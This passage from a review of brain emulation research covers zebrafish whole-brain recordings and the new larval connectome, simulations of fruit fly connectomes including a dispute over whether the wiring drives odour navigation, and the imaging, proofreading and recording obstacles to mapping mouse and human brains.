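By 2013, researchers could film about 80,000 neurons at once in a zebrafish larva, roughly 80% of its brain, by sweeping a thin sheet of light through the tissue. No other animal on the list comes close to that coverage. The ZAPBench recording covers more than 70,000 neurons in one larva over two hours.

For these recordings, researchers hold the fish's head still in a gel. Electrodes detect its attempts to swim, and a projected scene moves in response, so the fish behaves as if it were swimming through a virtual world. The recordings capture about one image of the brain per second, and the fastest neurons change roughly a hundred times faster than calcium imaging can follow. A newer method that images voltage directly has recorded 25,000 to 33,000 neurons at more than 200 images per second, but so far in only one fish.

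The larval zebrafish has no equivalent of the worm's stimulation atlas. Researchers can switch on chosen regions of its brain with light, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that reliably targeting single neurons is still difficult.

### The zebrafish connectome in 2026

Researchers now have a draft of the wiring map that was missing for the larval zebrafish. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* describes a joint project with Harvard and Google, in which researchers recorded the brain activity of a six-day-old larva and then sliced, imaged and traced the same brain. The map has about 140,000 neurons and includes sense organs and connections to muscles, so researchers can in principle follow a signal from sensation to movement.

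The larval zebrafish connectome covers the whole brain, but people are still correcting the tracing. Google Research's *Open datasets* calls it "the first complete connectome for a vertebrate", using "complete" to mean whole-brain coverage, and also says that the team finished a draft in 2026. Janelia says that the work is "not yet complete" and is releasing it in successive snapshots. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 3 September 2026) calls the released data preliminary and the fully proofread map "upcoming".

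Janelia estimates that correction would take one person about 35 years. Assuming 1,800 working hours a year, this comes to 27 minutes per neuron, about what Schons estimated for a fly. Laboratories that use the data early must agree not to submit papers or preprints before 1 December 2027, so few models based on this fish will probably be published before then. *Recurrent Networks across Inter- and Intra- Regions*, a Harvard conference poster from 2026, already presents some early findings. It describes loops of neurons in a larva with matched recordings and wiring, including loops among the hindbrain cells that send commands for movement.

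The neuron count also affects how complete the recordings look. The 80% figure assumes a brain of about 100,000 neurons. The fish in Fish Fire&Wire appears to be the one filmed for ZAPBench, and 70,000 recorded neurons would be only half of 140,000. Some of the extra neurons may lie outside the filmed area, but assessing a claim of "whole-brain" recording still requires knowing which total it uses.

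*A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) describes Fish1, a separate data set that combines electron microscopy of a seven-day-old larva with glowing labels for excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The labels provide some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses. Harvard University counts 187,053 cell bodies, of which about 41,000 carry one of the two labels. The neurons in Fish1 still need proofreading, which outside researchers can help with online.

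### Zebrafish models, with and without a body

Most zebrafish models predate the new map and cover single circuits. simZFish, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, reproduces the optomotor response, in which a fish swims to hold its place when the scene around it moves. They identified the types of neuron involved from recordings of 3,070 cells in 12 fish, and used the behaviour of 38 fish to work out how those types influence one another. Each unit in the model represents the average firing rate of a population of neurons.

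The virtual fish, simZFish, has seven body segments and a camera for each eye. Liu and colleagues compared its movements and internal activity with those of real larvae, then built a robot that could hold its position in flowing water by sight alone. simZFish is a good simulation of a circuit and has been tested unusually thoroughly, but the work concerns one reflex and the network has no individual neurons.

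Vishwanathan and colleagues (also 2024) instead built a simple model from the wiring, mapping about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes steady. They set the strength of each connection from synapse counts and used earlier experiments to determine which connections excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responds to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. So a wiring map can sometimes predict activity rather well, at least in a small circuit that physiologists had already studied for years. The model has no body, and it covers at most about 3% of the brain's neurons.

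Simulating a body adds further unknowns. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026) note in *The embodied brain* that builders often leave muscle strength as a free parameter because it is hard to measure, and that the forces of water on a swimming animal are hard to simulate. A builder can therefore adjust either one until the simulated animal swims properly.

### How well models predict activity

ZAPBench tests how well models predict brain activity without simulating a body. The fish was shown nine kinds of visual scene, such as moving stripes and flashes of light. Modellers train on 70% of the recording from eight kinds, then predict activity in held-back parts of the recording and in the ninth kind, which is left out of training. The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and measured brightness, so lower is better.

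Immer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network directly on video of brain activity, without first separating it into individual neurons. When the models were given only a short stretch of past activity, this network had a lower error than models that used each neuron's activity. With a longer stretch, the two approaches performed about equally well. In the condition held out from training, the network generalised better when predicting one step ahead than when predicting further ahead. Training it first on two other fish did not help.

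Worm models of the same kind have similar trouble predicting activity far ahead. Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, from how quickly the error fell as data was added, that predicting about two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. Neither project used a connectome.

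### Why a model needs both kinds of data

A simplified model shows why each animal's data leave so much open. Let x(t) be the activity of all the neurons at time t, and suppose that

x(t+1) = W x(t) + noise,

where each entry of the matrix W is the effect of one neuron on another. The model in *Bridging the gap* belongs to this family. A real brain needs more than this, but an emulation must at least get W right.

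A connectome shows which entries of the weight matrix W can be nonzero, but not their size and often not their sign. Models of the worm show the results of guessing these sizes and signs from synapse counts.

A recording without a map has the opposite weakness, because it can't determine the wiring. In a brain of 70,000 neurons, each neuron has 70,000 possible inputs, and so 70,000 unknown entries in W. Two hours of film at one image per second give only about 7,200 equations for each neuron, so infinitely many different wirings would fit the recording perfectly.

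Together, the two are much more informative. Fish1 has about 30 million synapses among some 180,000 cells, or around 170 per cell. If a map reduces each neuron's possible inputs to about that number, the 7,200 equations outnumber the unknowns by about 40 to 1.

That ratio is optimistic. Successive images of a brain look much alike, so they carry less information than the same number of independent images would. Fitting can also produce a false connection when the real cause is a neuropeptide or an unrecorded neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also want stimulation experiments, which exist for the worm but are mostly missing for the fish.

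Fish Fire&Wire supplies a map and recordings from the same fish. Modellers can therefore now run a shuffled control for a whole vertebrate brain and score it on activity they did not use for fitting.

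## What the fruit fly's wiring diagram can and cannot do

Fly researchers have had a wiring map of a whole adult brain since 2024, so they have already run many of the tests that zebrafish modellers can only now begin. But none of their maps comes with activity recordings from the same fly. They often simulate the wiring with almost no adjustment and see which known reflexes and behaviours appear, instead of fitting a model to one animal's activity.

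### Three maps of the adult fly

FlyWire, the map behind Eon's virtual fly, covers one female's brain and stops at the neck. Two maps from 2026 continue into the nerve cord and so include the motor neurons of the legs and wings. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), a map of another female. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) maps a male's brain and nerve cord.

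| Map | Fly | Coverage | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | Female | Brain | 139,255 | About 50 million |
| BANC | Female | Brain and nerve cord | 155,916 | About 42 million |
| Male central nervous system | Male | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | About 124 million |

The synapse counts for the two newer maps come from *The cyborg fly* by Muñoz Arias (2026), who prepared both maps for simulation. The male map has three times as many synapses as BANC, but much of the difference probably comes from how the maps were reconstructed rather than from the animals. Bates and colleagues could link only 18% of the synapses their software detected to identified cells on both sides.

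Correcting BANC took 155 people a combined 38.6 years of work. The male map took 44 years, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* from MRC LMB, a British laboratory that worked on the map. No single map yet covers the fly's whole nervous system. BANC and the male map both lack the lamina, the first layer of visual processing behind the eye, which FlyWire includes.

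### From a map to a running model

Many fly simulations use the model that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built from an early version of FlyWire with 127,400 neurons. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Let v be its voltage and g the input that it has recently received. Between spikes, they change as follows:

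τₘ dv/dt = (v₀ − v) + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

In the first equation, the voltage v drifts back towards its resting value v₀ of −52 millivolts (mV) with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds, while the input pushes it away. In the second, the input fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. When v rises above −45 mV, the neuron spikes, returns to −52 mV and does not respond to any input for 2.2 milliseconds.

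A spike reaches the next neuron 1.8 milliseconds later and changes that neuron's g by

sign × number of synapses × 0.275 mV.

The map gives the number of synapses in each connection, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines the connection's sign. Shiu and colleagues treat neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory (−1) and all others as excitatory (+1). A connection with ten synapses raises or lowers g by 2.75 mV. Because g decays before the voltage can reach it, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same time to make a resting neuron fire.

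The model uses the same values for every neuron, although *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the preprint on the male map, sorts that fly's neurons into 11,691 types. Mineault calls models of this kind "YOLO sims" because they skip the usual fitting of parameters. The only free value is the weight of 0.275 mV, which Shiu and colleagues chose so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would make MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in, but the weight does not determine which other neurons take part.

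### Predictions about feeding and grooming

Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 run out of 100 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar, and eight could activate MN9.

In a broader test, the team used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis lifted. The model had predicted that 11 types would lift it, and ten did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did.

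The model also made predictions that were hard to guess from the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, only the first group activated it strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. Three inhibitory neurons seem to explain the difference, because silencing them in the model let the second group activate the grooming neuron more strongly. In the feeding circuit, the model predicted that a class of taste neurons once linked to attraction would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and flies behaved that way.

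Across 164 such tests, 91% of the predictions matched the experiments. But most types in the 106-type screen have no effect on the proboscis, so always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 of them (87%). The model was right for 101 (95%). More impressively, it found 10 of the 14 types that do lift the proboscis. Outside the screen, its accuracy was 84%.

No neuron in the model fires unless something stimulates it, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. The model therefore missed a cell type that seems to trigger feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed on Usnea, a cell type that flies need for feeding and that probably works through neuropeptides. Shiu and colleagues do not expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate.

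These tests support the claim that the model is a partial brain emulation, covering two reflex circuits. They do not show that the other 99% or so of the neurons behave correctly, since even strong sugar stimulation activates only 455 neurons.

### Running the brain and nerve cord together

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the same equations and values to BANC. Their network has 172,433 units, more than the map's neuron count, partly because it includes 6,404 cells that the map labels as non-neuronal, which have almost no effect.

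Before adding a body, the team tested 15 pathways whose role in behaviour was already known. To pass, a pathway had to activate its target, lose at least half of that effect in a shuffled network, and meet a criterion, written down in advance, based on what the pathway does in a real fly. Seven passed:

- sugar activating MN9
- bitter taste suppressing that response
- two combinations of visual neurons triggering the escape neuron
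- two steering commands
- one command for grooming with the front legs

A pathway's share of the target's input mattered most. Pathways that supplied at least 2% could activate the target if the stimulation was strong enough, but those that supplied 0.03% or less could not.

Some of the seven passes are weak. The steering commands passed because they raised activity in the leg motor neurons on the side the team stimulated. In the virtual body, this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Sugar made MN9 fire only 1.9 times a second, compared with about 93 in the original FlyWire model at the same rate of stimulation. Muñoz Arias, who selected BANC's neurons and synapses differently, got about 20. So how researchers prepare a map can change a result tenfold, even with the same equations.

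Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physics model of a fly's body that comes with its own stepping controller. Every 50 milliseconds, the simulation goes through the following steps:

1. The odour at each antenna sets how fast the smell neurons on that side fire, and dark shapes looming ahead activate visual neurons.
2. The network runs for 50 milliseconds.
3. Activity in the leg motor neurons adjusts the length of each leg's stride.
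4. Software computes a "valence" from the output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning about smells. It counts spikes from the output neurons that promote approach and subtracts those from the ones that promote avoidance.
5. A hand-written rule compares the odour on the left and right, and shortens the strides on one side so that the fly turns.

Twenty simulated flies each explored nine arenas containing 32 odour sources in total, many of them behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources with the real wiring and 18% with wiring shuffled so that each neuron kept its sign and number of connections. When the team replayed the intact flies' leg commands from a slightly different starting direction, without sensory feedback, the flies reached 2%.

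Minnick and colleagues also let the simulated fly learn. In real flies, dopamine weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when an odour accompanies something bad. The team let 8,377 connections weaken in this way while a simulated punishment signal was on. All 20 flies reached the odour source before training, and none did afterwards.

At first, this was not learning about the odour, because punishment without any odour had the same effect. About 68% of the mushroom body's Kenyon cells, which represent smells, fired whatever the odour, compared with 5–10% in a real fly, and most kept firing even without one. The team traced the problem to one class of synapse in the antennal lobe, the first relay for smell, and reduced its strength to 15% of the original value. They chose this correction by matching the Kenyon cells' activity to that of real flies. After this one correction, the simulated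 flies avoided the source only if the punishment had come with the odour.

### What appeared without help

Muñoz Arias ran BANC and the male map in bodies for walking and flight, with every stand-in labelled and able to be switched off. The study also used several kinds of shuffled network, from one that mixed connections across the whole nervous system to one that swapped partners only within a cell type. Before testing smell and the later behaviours, Muñoz Arias edited the networks by correcting the sign of one important inhibitory cell type in BANC and removing some connections in the antennal lobe.

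The wiring produced several specific functions in both flies. Sugar on the mouthparts extended the proboscis. When something pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 set-ups that replaced the muscles with motors, springs or other muscle models. Descending neurons could also increase wing power and steer the fly in flight. A dark disc growing larger on one side triggered a take-off signal only in the male.

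Feeding persisted when connections were shuffled within cell types, which suggests that an emulation could get this behaviour right without copying any individual fly's exact connections. Feeding almost disappeared when Muñoz Arias shuffled the number of synapses per connection. In most tests, the leg reflex also depended on which individual neurons connected to each other.

The leg circuits reliably produced a rhythm only in a "rate model", which tracks each neuron's average firing rate instead of its spikes. They hardly ever produced one in the spiking model. It is uncertain how much this rhythm depends on the real wiring. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (2026) reports rhythms in both real and rewired networks, and finds that the real wiring coordinates opposing muscles best. In Muñoz Arias's tests, the rhythm weakened when a shuffle moved connections between legs, largely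 returned when the shuffle kept each neuron within its own leg's circuit, and vanished when synapse counts were assigned to the wrong connections.

Neither network could make the fly stand or walk on six legs, and in free flight the fly tipped over within a quarter of a second. Muñoz Arias therefore added a ready-made walking controller and a trained flight controller. The descending neurons could send commands to these controllers but could not replace them.

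This failure does not prove that coordination lies outside the wiring. The networks lack several features of real neurons, and the simulated flying body may also be wrong. It damps rotation in about half a wingbeat, compared with about two in real flies, so even an accurate simulated nervous system could fail to stabilise it.

### The dispute over odour navigation

Muñoz Arias also rebuilt the odour experiment from its published description and came to a different conclusion about why the fly found the food. The rebuild shows what happens when the valence is the same for every network. The table gives the average number of sources reached out of 32, using BANC:

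| Network | Minnick and colleagues | Rebuild | Rebuild with valence fixed at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 | 23.5 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.80 | 6.2 | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body removed | 3.45 | 2.7 | 24.8 |
| None (random walk) | 2.20 | 1.9 | Not applicable |

Once the valence was fixed, the fly did as well with shuffled wiring or without a mushroom body. When Muñoz Arias switched off the hand-written odour rule but kept the real wiring, the fly reached 1.9 sources, the same as a random walk.

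The rule itself explains both results. It multiplies the strides on the side with more odour by

1 − 0.8 × |e| × v,

where e is the difference in odour between the two sides, on a scale from −1 to 1, and v is the valence. The result cannot fall below 0.3. With the real wiring, Minnick and colleagues measured a valence of 1.41, so a clear difference in odour cuts the strides on that side to 30% and the fly turns sharply towards the smell. With shuffled wiring, the valence was 0.11 and the strides stayed at about 91%, so the fly hardly turned. The rule finds the direction of the odour by itself, and the network only determines how strongly the fly responds.

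The two studies disagree less about the facts than about how to describe them. Minnick and colleagues had already fixed the valence in a smaller arena with three sources. In that test, flies without a mushroom body reached all three sources, and flies with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 on average. The team acknowledges that this does not show "that the connectome computes the turn", but also writes that "the navigation comes from the measured wiring", which is too strong. The mushroom body's output was almost identical in every run with the real wiring, at 154 spikes per time step, so a constant could have replaced it before any learning.

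The rebuild has its own weaknesses. It reached 71% of the sources rather than 95%, missing the accuracy standard Muñoz Arias had set beforehand, and Muñoz Arias had to fill in details such as the arena layouts. In the male map, shuffled wiring beat the real wiring by 23.6 sources to 19.7, but the valence was rescaled for each network in a way that helped the shuffled ones. These weaknesses don't undermine the main criticism, because the original team got much the same result in its own test with a fixed valence.

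A narrower version of the original claim remains. The real wiring carries a strong signal from the smell neurons to the mushroom body's output, and this shuffle destroys it. The learning experiment also stands for now, since Muñoz Arias did not repeat it. A constant would not be enough in that experiment, because the valence has to change sign after training.

Muñoz Arias's paper is dated 25 November 2026, and Minnick's team does not appear to have replied yet.

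### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would remove the odour rule and make the network compute the turn. Each antenna would stimulate only its own smell neurons, and the fly would steer only through the neurons that control its legs. If the fly then found the food with its real wiring but not with shuffled wiring, that would be evidence for a navigation circuit. To show that the fly was using its senses, the test would also have to show that replayed leg commands did not lead it to the food.

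Muñoz Arias has tried something close to this, using a walking controller that takes commands only from descending neurons. The fly reached 5.0 sources with BANC and 3.9 with the male map, and it did about as well with replayed commands. This counts against the navigation claim, but not conclusively. The odour from a source 15 millimetres away differed by less than 1% between the antennae, which may have been too small a difference for the model to use. When a strong odour was right next to one antenna, the male fly turned towards it, but only after Muñoz Arias let an extra type of descending neuron contribute to steering. The test therefore needs odours that a real fly could follow with the same information.

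The type of shuffle matters too. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, applied two standard shuffles to a compressed FlyWire map. In both shuffled networks, more than 10% of the smell system's output went straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring. Such shortcuts could help a shuffled network steer, or could bypass the circuit being tested. A fair control should also preserve the number of steps between the senses and the muscles.

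Finally, the researchers would need to compare the model with living flies. If silencing a neuron ruined navigation in the model but not in the animal, the model would be finding food differently from a fly.

### Controllers trained on the fly's wiring

Other groups adapt the wiring instead of running it as it is. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses FlyWire as the layout of an artificial neural network. Each neuron holds 32 numbers instead of a voltage, and training sets how it responds to its inputs. Other trained components translate the fly's sensory input into neural activity and that activity into movements. The network first learned to imitate an existing controller and then improved through reinforcement learning. It can make a virtual fruit fly walk, turn and fly steadily.

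With the real wiring, the fly's heading was off by an average of 8.3° on the sharpest turns, compared with 13.6° for a shuffled version with the same training and 13.9° for a standard neural network. So FlyWire's wiring can be a useful starting point for a trained controller.

The controller may not work like a fly's brain, even if it walks well. FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord, so a trained component has to do the cord's job. Jin and colleagues also treat glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu and colleagues treat it as inhibitory and report that about 24% of FlyWire's neurons release it. When Shiu's team tried the excitatory setting, their model no longer responded correctly to bitter taste. Training can evidently produce good walking even if a large share of neurons are wrongly treated as excitatory or inhibitory.

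The advantage of real wiring may not be general either. Park let simulated foragers evolve for 600 generations and found no overall benefit from fly wiring. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) trained models of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. In their pilot study, networks with the most heavily shuffled wiring held a heading over a short period as well as those with real wiring. The trained networks were also fragile. Changing all the weights by 1% in the most damaging way raised the typical error from 3° to 21°, and synapse counts measure connection strength far less precisely than that.

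### What the maps leave out

The untrained models show more clearly which missing features matter, because builders can add one and run the same tests again.

Electrical synapses are the simplest case. When a fly escapes a threat, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers its jump muscle. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between the giant fibre and the jump muscle's motor neurons, because most of the signal passes through electrical synapses that the map does not record. In the model of Minnick and colleagues, the jump signal failed until they manually added a connection worth at least 104 synapses on each side. Missing electrical synapses probably also explain the runaway activity in the antennal lobe. Some neurons there excite their neighbours largely through electrical synapses, but the model treats their chemical synapses as full-strength excitation.

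Background activity is harder to add. Real neurons fire even without a stimulus, and some of the fly's steering neurons work by reducing that activity on one side of the body. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron random input about twice a second, two of these neurons began to reduce leg activity on their own side, as they do in real flies. But the same input weakened the response to sugar so much that it failed its test. Realistic background activity would have to differ between neurons, and the wiring diagram does not show how.

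None of these untrained models includes neuromodulation. A thirsty fly, for example, extends its proboscis to water, but water alone had no effect in the network of Minnick and colleagues. Researchers could add a setting for thirst, but they would need to know which neurons thirst affects and by how much.

Most plasticity is missing too. The learning experiment let fewer than 0.1% of the network's connections change, and the punishment signal came from the software instead of the fly's own dopamine neurons. The other connections stayed fixed, so the simulated fly could learn to avoid a smell but could not form most other memories a real fly can.

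## What separates the mouse and the human from the fly

Fly researchers can add a missing feature to a model and rerun it because they start from a map of the whole brain. Nobody has such a map for any mammal. The largest pieces of mammalian brain that researchers have mapped down to the synapse are about a cubic millimetre each, one from a mouse and one from a human.

### A cubic millimetre of each

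The mouse sample comes from the visual cortex and was produced by a project called MICrONS. According to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, the project took more than 150 scientists over seven years. They first filmed about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes, and then sliced and imaged the same tissue. One of the project's leaders regards this combination of structure and function in a single experiment as the project's unique feature (Princeton University, 2025).

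The human sample is a thin slab of temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. Jain (2024) reports in *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* that a Harvard team cut it into more than 5,000 slices and that imaging alone took 326 days.

| Sample | Share of the brain | Neurons | Synapses detected | Proofread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 1 mm³ | 0.2% | About 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 axons (January 2025) |
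| Human, 1.05 mm³ | 0.00009% | About 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons |

The human share is based on a brain volume of 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues give the share as 0.00007% in some places and 0.000001% in another, and the second figure is almost 90 times too small.

The mouse sample has slightly fewer neurons than a fly's whole brain but ten times as many synapses, averaging more than 4,000 per neuron against the fly's 360 or so. Because the sample is only a fragment, many of its neurons receive signals from other parts of the brain, and the map can't show where those signals come from.

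The next step is about ten times larger. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched BRAIN CONNECTS, which gave 11 projects $150 million over five years. According to NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, the programme aims for a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain and a coarser one of the human brain. For now, its projects cover much less. Allen Institute's *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque* describes a plan to map 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain, a little over 2% of the whole. A Harvard-led team is attempting the same volume in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Zanichelli and colleagues report that changes in NIH funding seemed to affect the Harvard project in early 2025, although the technical work appeared to continue.

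### Imaging a whole brain

At 10 nanometres per voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan side by side. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes lower the average to between 100 and 200 million. Running day and night, 20 microscopes would need about four years to image the whole brain at an average of 200 million voxels a second each, or about eight years at 100 million.

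Even that may be optimistic, because at the pace of the human project, a single microscope would need more than 400 years to image a mouse brain, about five times as long as the higher rate implies. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes working for a decade. Forrest Collman, who worked on MICrONS, told Zimmer (2025) of *The New York Times* that mapping a human brain feels "outside the range of what is possible" for now.

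Expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling method proposed for the worm, needs only a light microscope, which is much cheaper than an electron microscope. One version, LICONN, enlarges mouse cortex about 16-fold in each direction, so an ordinary laboratory microscope can distinguish details 20 nanometres apart across the image and 50 nanometres apart in depth. LICONN imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, which is roughly the pace of the electron microscope in the human project.

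LICONN also shows some of the chemistry that electron microscopy misses. Fluorescent labels distinguish excitatory from inhibitory synapses and reveal some electrical synapses, which are missing from the fly maps. A faster optical system, ExA-SPIM, can image an entire expanded mouse brain in 24 hours per colour, but its resolution is 250 nanometres at best, which is far too coarse to trace every neuron. Researchers would like to combine LICONN's preparation with optics that fast, but they haven't yet shown that a whole brain can swell as much as LICONN requires without distorting.

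X-rays pass through thick tissue, so researchers can cut far fewer slices. The brightest beams come from synchrotrons, large particle accelerators with long waiting lists. An international collaboration called SYNAPSE has imaged tissue at one cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in a little over two years. However, its target resolution is 300 nanometres, six times the width of the thinnest nerve fibres. Other groups have resolved single synapses with X-rays, but only in small samples treated to withstand the radiation.

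All these methods produce enormous files. At two bytes per voxel, images of a mouse brain take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), compared with 80 terabytes for a fly's brain. A human brain would need 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Storage is probably the easiest obstacle to overcome, because one compression method shrinks electron microscope images by up to 128 times without spoiling the tracing. That would reduce the mouse images to about 8,000 terabytes, which an ordinary data centre can hold. Searching and analysing a map of that size would still be difficult.

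### Proofreading and barcodes

Proofreading is a bigger obstacle. T. Macrina told Zanichelli and colleagues that proofreading a pyramidal neuron in mouse cortex, one of the hardest types to trace, takes about 40 hours. If all 8.6 million neurons in the mouse's neocortex took that long, proofreading them would take about 190,000 years of full-time work, compared with 33 years for the whole FlyWire map. Reviewers spent only about 3.5 hours on each neuron in the human sample, probably because the slab is 0.17 millimetres thick and most axons soon leave it.

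Software is quickly reducing the work. PATHFINDER, an AI system that Januszewski and colleagues described in 2025, generates many ways of joining a neuron's fragments, then uses a second model to select a result with a plausible shape over a larger area. On one kind of high-quality image data, it increased proofreading speed 84-fold. The same gain would cut the time for a neuron that takes 40 hours to about half an hour, close to the time for a fly neuron. The mouse neocortex would still take more than 2,000 working years, so a whole mouse brain needs either further gains of this size or a different method.

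Barcoding is the main alternative. Instead of following a neuron's shape through every slice, researchers give each neuron a molecular label that they can recognise wherever part of that neuron appears. Balwit, in *Barcoding Brains*, describes the version that the non-profit E11 Bio is developing for a whole mouse brain:

1. Harmless viruses carry genes for a set of marker proteins into the living brain.
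2. Each neuron takes up a random selection of the genes and fills itself with the matching proteins.
3. Researchers remove the brain, expand the tissue and wash it with fluorescent antibodies, each of which sticks to one protein.
4. They repeat the washing and imaging with different antibodies until they have checked for every protein.
5. Software joins fragments that carry the same combination.

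Protein barcodes let software match two pieces of an axon even if the slice between them is missing, whereas ordinary tracing has to be almost perfect along the axon's whole length. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, barcoding with E11 Bio's 18 proteins made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than labelling in a single colour.

Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁸ combinations, or about 262,000. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so on average about 270 would share each barcode. Most of those neurons would be far apart, so their positions would distinguish them. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 proteins, only about 10 million of a human brain's roughly 80 billion neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

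The harder problem is getting the genes into every cell. A virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. The proteins also spread unevenly, so the tip of a long axon may appear to carry a different barcode from its cell body. Neurons have to make the proteins while they are alive, so researchers could not barcode a donated human brain after death. Barcoding could therefore solve the problem for mice but not for people.

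Other groups use strands of DNA or RNA as barcodes and read them with sequencing machines. NINDS, the US neurology institute, lists several such projects among the BRAIN CONNECTS grants. Sequencing can already show, for more than 100,000 neurons, which regions their axons reach. Mapping individual connections this way has worked for only a few hundred neurons, because it is hard to get the barcodes to the synapses and read them there.

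### Why nobody can record a whole mammalian brain

Physics limits recording brain activity more tightly than imaging brain tissue, because recording has to happen in a living brain, while researchers can in principle image dead tissue for as long as they like.

Brain tissue scatters light, so an ordinary fluorescence microscope images no deeper than about 0.3 millimetres. Two-photon microscopy uses infrared light, which scatters less, and makes the fluorescent protein glow only where two photons arrive almost together, at the focus of the beam. This extends the range to 0.6–0.8 millimetres. Using three photons extends it to 1–1.3 millimetres but heats the tissue more. A mouse's brain is several millimetres deep, so even three-photon microscopy can't image most of it.

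Even within reach, covering more neurons means recording each one less well. The laser visits one point at a time, so every added neuron leaves less time and less light for the others. The main methods in mice show the trade-off:

| Method | Neurons at once | Measurements per second |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium imaging, head held still | Up to 1 million | 2 |
| Calcium imaging in MICrONS | 75,000 | 6–10 |
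| Calcium imaging, mouse moving freely | About 1,000 | 15–40 |
| Voltage imaging | Over 300 | 400 |
| Electrodes | Hundreds to a few thousand | 10,000 or more |

The largest of these recordings covers about 1.4% of the mouse's neurons, nearly all near the surface, and is too slow to separate most spikes. Electrodes can go deeper, but each one displaces tissue, and inserting enough to cover the brain would destroy it. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of 11 laboratories, reached 267 regions by inserting probes 547 times in 115 mice. Pooling data from many animals shows what each region tends to do, but not what a whole brain is doing at any one moment.

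Optical methods can't yet be used in people because they require altering the neurons' genes. A modern probe can record about 100 neurons at once during brain surgery, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable technology that could record every neuron in a mouse at a useful speed. The only exception they allow is "neural dust", a scheme for scattering tiny ultrasound-powered sensors through the brain. It has so far worked only in the nerves and muscles of rodents.

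### Inferring function from structure

Builders of a mouse emulation will therefore have to work out what most neurons do without ever having recorded them. Suppose that s stands for everything a scan can show about a synapse, such as its size, its position and the receptors it contains, and p for the values that a model needs, such as its strength and speed. Researchers want a rule h such that

p ≈ h(s).

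They would learn h from tissue where they can measure both s and p, then apply it to the rest of the brain.

One part of the rule has experimental support. Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue with an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. This is better evidence than fly modellers had when they used the number of synapses as a proxy for strength. But strength is only one of the values a model needs, and the result comes from a single region of the cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues propose extending the experiment by mapping the receptors at each synapse, to find the smallest set of molecules that predicts how the synapse behaves.

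Another way to fill in missing values is to train a model to perform the circuit's task. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modeled 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system, using its real wiring. They left the strengths and speeds of each cell type as unknowns and trained the model to detect motion in film clips. The trained model reproduced known properties of the living circuit, including which cells respond to which direction of movement, although the team had not fitted it to recordings of those cells. The result depended heavily on correct wiring and connection signs.

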